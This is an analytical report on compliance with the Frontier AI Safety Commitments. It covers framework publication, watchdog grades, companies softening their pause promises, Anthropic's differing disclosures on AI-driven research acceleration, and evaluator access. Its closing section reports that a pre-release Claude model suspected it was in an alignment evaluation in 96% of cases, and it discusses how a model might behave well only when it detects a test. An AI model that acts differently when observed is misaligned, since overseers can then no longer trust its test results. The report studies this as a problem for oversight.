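Nobody appears to have scored the companies on the same rubric since. Wang and colleagues revised their paper in September 2025, but their evidence still ended in December 2024, so the scores are now almost two years old. Newer scorecards use different criteria and scales. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), for example, companies can get partial credit on each criterion. A higher or lower score on one of these scorecards therefore does not show that a company's conduct has changed.

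Repeating the exercise would be fairly easy, because Wang and colleagues published their search scripts, their sources and the reason for each score. But the rubric would miss some improvements. OpenAI's public detector, for example, would not raise the company's score, because OpenAI had already received the point for a tool that the public could not use.

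## The Frontier AI Safety Commitments: comparing what companies disclose

Missing documents are easier to interpret under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, because each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. Outsiders can compare these frameworks across companies and over time, and can sometimes compare what a company tells the public with what it tells evaluators and investors.

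### Which parts outsiders can check

The commitments have an introduction, which contains the promise to publish, and eight numbered paragraphs. The promises in AGORA's copy of the text differ greatly in how much evidence they leave.

| Promise | What outsiders can see | What they usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework by February 2025 | Whether a document appeared, and when | – |
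| Set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable | Whether the framework contains thresholds, and how clear they are | Whether the company applies them honestly |
| Assess risks, including before deployment | The test results that the company publishes | Results that it keeps to itself |
| Assign responsibility for safety within the company | The roles that the company describes | Whether the people in those roles can stop a release |
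| Hold back a model if its risks can't be kept below the thresholds | Which models the company releases | Models it held back, and the reasoning behind each release |

The commitments also state that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". A vague threshold therefore falls short of the pledge, although the text does not specify whether outsiders must be able to make the assessment.

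### Who published a framework

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, keeps a list of the signatories' documents. By December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* showed the following:

| Status | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Published a safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Published something narrower | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on its devices) |
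| Had not published a framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

The compliance rate for publication was therefore 12 out of 20, or 60%, rising to 70% if IBM's and Samsung's documents count. Neither figure is adjusted for lateness. Several companies, including Meta, published on time but only in the last days before the summit.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, applied a stricter standard just after the deadline and judged that ten of the sixteen original signatories had not publicly fulfilled every component of the pledge. Six of the sixteen received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-.

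Meta, for example, appears on METR's list because it published a framework, but The Midas Project counted it among the ten companies that fell short. Both can be right, since the pledge specified what a framework should contain as well as when it was due.

Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), two of the companies with missing frameworks, had still not published them by 3 June 2026, almost 16 months after the deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). This is a clear breach of a voluntary pledge, because the companies had promised to publish by a set date.

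Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights, since businesses using those models can add their own safety controls. That argument doesn't explain why Mistral didn't publish the framework it had promised. Meta, which had also released model weights, published one. Mistral may have an unpublished framework, because it signed the EU's code of practice, which requires companies to supply one to the EU's AI Office, but supplying it to a regulator would not fulfil the promise to publish it.

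### What the twelve frameworks contain

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks. Nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that would make a model dangerous without new safeguards. Nine describe conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development.

The pledge called for all three, but only six frameworks had them: those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Cohere's had none. These counts record only whether a framework addresses a subject, so a firm rule and a heavily qualified one count equally.

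SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management, looked more closely at the same twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. It scored each company's framework on 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

SaferAI took the criteria for those scores from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The companies had not promised to meet them, so the scores are not compliance rates. SaferAI accepts that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But it calculates that a company that combined the best practices from the twelve frameworks would score 54%, so higher scores seem achievable.

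The wording that SaferAI criticises matters more for judging the pledge. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and many thresholds depend on undefined words such as "severe". A company whose framework says it "may consider" a pause can continue development without breaking its own rules.

Companies' safety tests are also hard to compare with the pledge. The signatories promised to assess risks before deploying a model, but the text does not specify whether use by a company's own staff counts as deployment. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". No other company in the index disclosed how its external tests related to internal use, so OpenAI's statement doesn't show that it did worse than the others.

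### How the Future of Life Institute grades companies

The Future of Life Institute campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Its summer 2026 index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, including safety frameworks and information sharing. The institute's staff collected public documents, news reports and companies' answers to its survey.

Seven outside experts then graded the companies: David Krueger, Sharon Li, Tegan Maharaj, Sneha Revanur, Stuart Russell, Robert Trager and Yi Zeng. Each graded only the areas that matched their expertise and could weight the indicators within an area as they liked. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the six areas for an overall grade. It keeps the individual grades confidential.

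| Company | Signed in Seoul | Published a framework | Grade for safety frameworks | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D- | D- |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D | F |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F | F |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F | F |

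The index gives OpenAI an overall grade of C in its table but C+ in one passage. The C appears to be correct, because OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 needed for a C+.

The grades don't reliably show which companies kept the Seoul pledge. Alibaba never signed it and Z.ai signed it without publishing a framework, yet they have the same grades. xAI published a framework and still failed overall. The Seoul commitments are only one of ten indicators for information sharing. If every indicator in that area had equal weight, the commitments would account for less than 2% of the overall grade, although the separate grade for safety frameworks assesses many of the same things.

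The index's evidence sheet on the Seoul commitments is more useful for checking compliance. It lists the frameworks of Anthropic and Meta as "substantially implemented" and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as in progress. But according to the sheet, Anthropic's status comes from the company's own survey answer, and the wording for Meta is nearly the same. The institute says it can't independently verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. A company that is frank about unfinished work may therefore look worse than a less candid one.

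Axios points out that several of the experts share the institute's serious concerns about advanced AI. Those concerns could make the grades harsher, but they don't affect whether Mistral published a framework.

### Missed and disputed dates

xAI published a draft framework at the time of the summit and said it would release a revised version within three months. It missed that date, 10 May 2025, and does not appear to have explained why. It published the final version in August, after it had released its Grok 4 model in July.

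Whether xAI also missed the original deadline depends on whether a draft counts. The draft applied only to models that xAI was not yet developing, so it did not limit the models people were using. The Midas Project listed xAI among the companies that fell short. The May date is easier to judge, because xAI chose it and there was no revised document by then.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and opened it to free users within days, without publishing a safety report. It published a short report about three weeks later and a fuller one at the end of April. In August, 60 British politicians signed an open letter about the release, accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments.

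Google had initially said the model was an experimental release and that it would publish a report when the model became generally available. It replied to the letter that it was keeping its commitments and that the model had gone through safety checks.

The politicians had a good point about users, who could not read about the model's risks in the first weeks. Calling a model experimental doesn't protect the people using it. But the Seoul signatories' pledge to report their models' capabilities and limitations set no deadline, so the delay went against the pledge's purpose more clearly than its wording. A future pledge could prevent this dispute by requiring companies to publish the report on the day of release.

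### Weaker promises to pause

In the most important Seoul commitment, companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they can't keep its risks below their thresholds. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their versions of this promise. All four were among the six companies whose frameworks had contained every element METR looked for.

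Anthropic made the clearest change. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. In February 2026 it replaced this with a promise to consider a pause, depending partly on what its competitors were doing. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while less careful ones continued, the world could be less safe.

Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Under Google's framework, the company's adoption of some measures depends on whether other companies adopt similar ones, because Google says these measures do much less good if only one company takes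 them.

Meta said in its 2025 framework that it would stop development if a model reached the critical risk threshold and the company could not reduce the risk. The experts who graded Meta for the index found that it had since retreated from this promise.

The companies' argument has some force. If a dangerous model will be available anyway, one company's pause may achieve little, and the company would lose influence over how others behave. But this was equally true in May 2024, when the companies signed a text with no exception for competitors' conduct. One of the experts also warned that if every company has such an exception, each can point to the others and none has to stop.

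In the first half of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind all expressed support for the option of a pause. According to the index, every proposal depended on companies in several countries pausing at the same time under rules they could verify, and no company offered to pause first.

### Whether a revised promise is a broken one

Under the Seoul text, signatories' approaches "may evolve in the future", as long as the companies announce the changes and give their reasons. A company that publishes a new framework with an explanation has followed that procedure.

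The scope of this permission is debatable, but it makes more sense to read the clause as letting companies change how they measure and reduce risks, while still requiring them to hold back a model if they fail. Read literally, the clause covers the approaches set out in all eight paragraphs, including the promise in the fourth to hold back a dangerous model. A signatory could then abandon even that promise by publishing its reasons, and the pledge would contain almost nothing that a company could not drop.

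Even on the stricter reading, weakening the promise is different from breaking it. The promise applies only when a company can't keep a model's risks below its thresholds. If a company rewrites its framework before this happens, it has withdrawn an assurance that governments and the public relied on, but it has not yet released a model that it promised to hold back. Showing a breach of the old promise would require evidence that a model had crossed the old threshold without adequate safeguards and that the company had continued anyway.

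A tester can look for such evidence by applying the old framework to the new model. Suppose a company promised in 2025 to pause if a model could do a certain task, then removed the promise in 2026. If its next safety report shows that the new model can do the task, the revision removed a pause that the old framework would have required. Vague thresholds make this comparison difficult, which is another reason to want measurable ones.

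The tester also needs a dated copy of every version. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, four published between September 2023 and May 2025 and five since February 2026. SaferAI recommends looking for a log that gives the reason for each change, because without one outsiders struggle to tell whether a change is a sensible update or a retreat from earlier commitments.

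California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million when they violate it, although SaferAI notes that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The law makes frameworks more than voluntary promises, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less, because they can't be fined for ignoring a rule they have removed.

### What Anthropic told the public, METR and investors

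Companies can also describe the same facts differently to different audiences. The best-documented case concerns how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. This speedup matters because if AI helps build better AI, progress could become too fast for safety work to keep up.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a threshold in Anthropic's policy for AI-driven acceleration of AI research. The company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated research among the recent changes to the policy.

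METR read both the public version of that report and a private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the wording of the two. The table adds what Anthropic told investors in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the American public.

| Date in 2026 | Audience | What Anthropic said about the acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| August | The public | AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
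| August | METR | Its central estimate was just below 2 and more likely too high than too low, but it was "plausible" that the factor exceeded 2 |
| Early November | Investors | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | Investors | It had met the threshold |

The two August versions make the cleanest comparison because the company, subject and date are the same. Both put the best estimate below 2, so the public statement did not contradict the private one, but it left out the uncertainty. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

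METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models had been low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed its early warning threshold. METR's disagreement with the public report was therefore about how fast research was accelerating.

METR also made its own estimate for October. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times. With a range that wide, nobody could reliably tell 1.97 from 2, so a report that treated 2 as a clear line sounded more certain than the evidence allowed. *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly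 accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Scripps News, 2026) described the company as developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, without limiting this to well-specified tasks.

The investor filings are harder to compare with the August report, because three months had passed and Anthropic had newer models. In the amended filing of 10 November, the company said it had based its finding that it met the threshold on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. This explanation fits the policy, which counts expected as well as observed acceleration. It also lets Anthropic maintain that its August statement was correct at the time.

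But within about a week, the company went from saying it "may imminently meet" the threshold to saying it had met it, and METR published its findings during that week. METR's work may have influenced the change, although the timing alone can't prove it. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, had argued on 6 November that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold.

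A company also has different incentives with each audience. Investors can sue if a filing omits an important risk, so a company has good reason to mention a threshold it might soon reach. A public risk report carries less legal danger, and a company may prefer to sound in control there. A tester who finds a warning in a securities filing should therefore check whether the company gave the public the same warning.

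Anthropic probably did not break the Seoul pledge here. Signatories may withhold sensitive commercial information from the public and share it with trusted outsiders, and Anthropic shared far more with METR. This exception would justify withholding the figures behind the estimate, but it is a weaker reason for omitting the uncertainty, since Anthropic could have written that the factor might already exceed 2 without explaining why.

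### Evaluators' access and companies' redactions

METR found the difference only because Anthropic gave it internal data, and readers now have to trust METR. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because rival developers could use the confidential details to speed up their own work. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. The report also says that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

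The number of redactions is a poor measure of an evaluator's independence. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR reviewed another part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed that review but redacted nothing. However, the reviewers had seen only the internal version of the report and none of the wider data that METR used in November, so they had less to reveal that Anthropic might want to redact.

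An evaluator can also find weaknesses without secret data. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, which METR thought was weak evidence because of its sample size, the wording of its questions and the general difficulty of getting accurate answers to such surveys. METR was criticizing Anthropic's reasoning, whereas the November reviewers could also compare the company's public and private statements.

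### Models that suspect a test

The Seoul signatories promised to test their models for severe risks, and their frameworks rely on the results. Those results are useful only if a model behaves in ordinary use as it did in the test. Volkswagen's cars passed laboratory emissions tests because their software detected the tests and lowered emissions. An AI model may also detect a test, even if nobody designed it to.

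The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tests AI models before companies release them. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release Claude model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

In the 96% of cases where the model suspected a test, it might have behaved just as well without the suspicion. This is hard to determine from the tests, because they include so few cases in which the model had no such suspicion.

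A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. A tester runs 1,000 independent scenarios. The model suspects a test in 960 of them and behaves well in all 1,000. If suspicion makes no difference, the formula for zero failures gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the model's true rate of bad behaviour, with 95% confidence. If the model always behaves well when it suspects a test, only the other 40 scenarios are informative, and the upper bound rises to 7.2%. Even that may be too low, since the model could have suspected a test in some of those 40 without revealing it.

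In its August risk report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe". A company can therefore keep its promise to test a model, publish the results honestly and still give a misleading picture of how the model will behave.

More realistic tests would help, but comparing tests with ordinary use is more direct. A company could take a random sample of its model's real tasks, count how often the model broke its rules, and publish this rate beside the rate from similar test scenarios. Companies hold the records of real use, so an outside auditor could do this only with access to those records.
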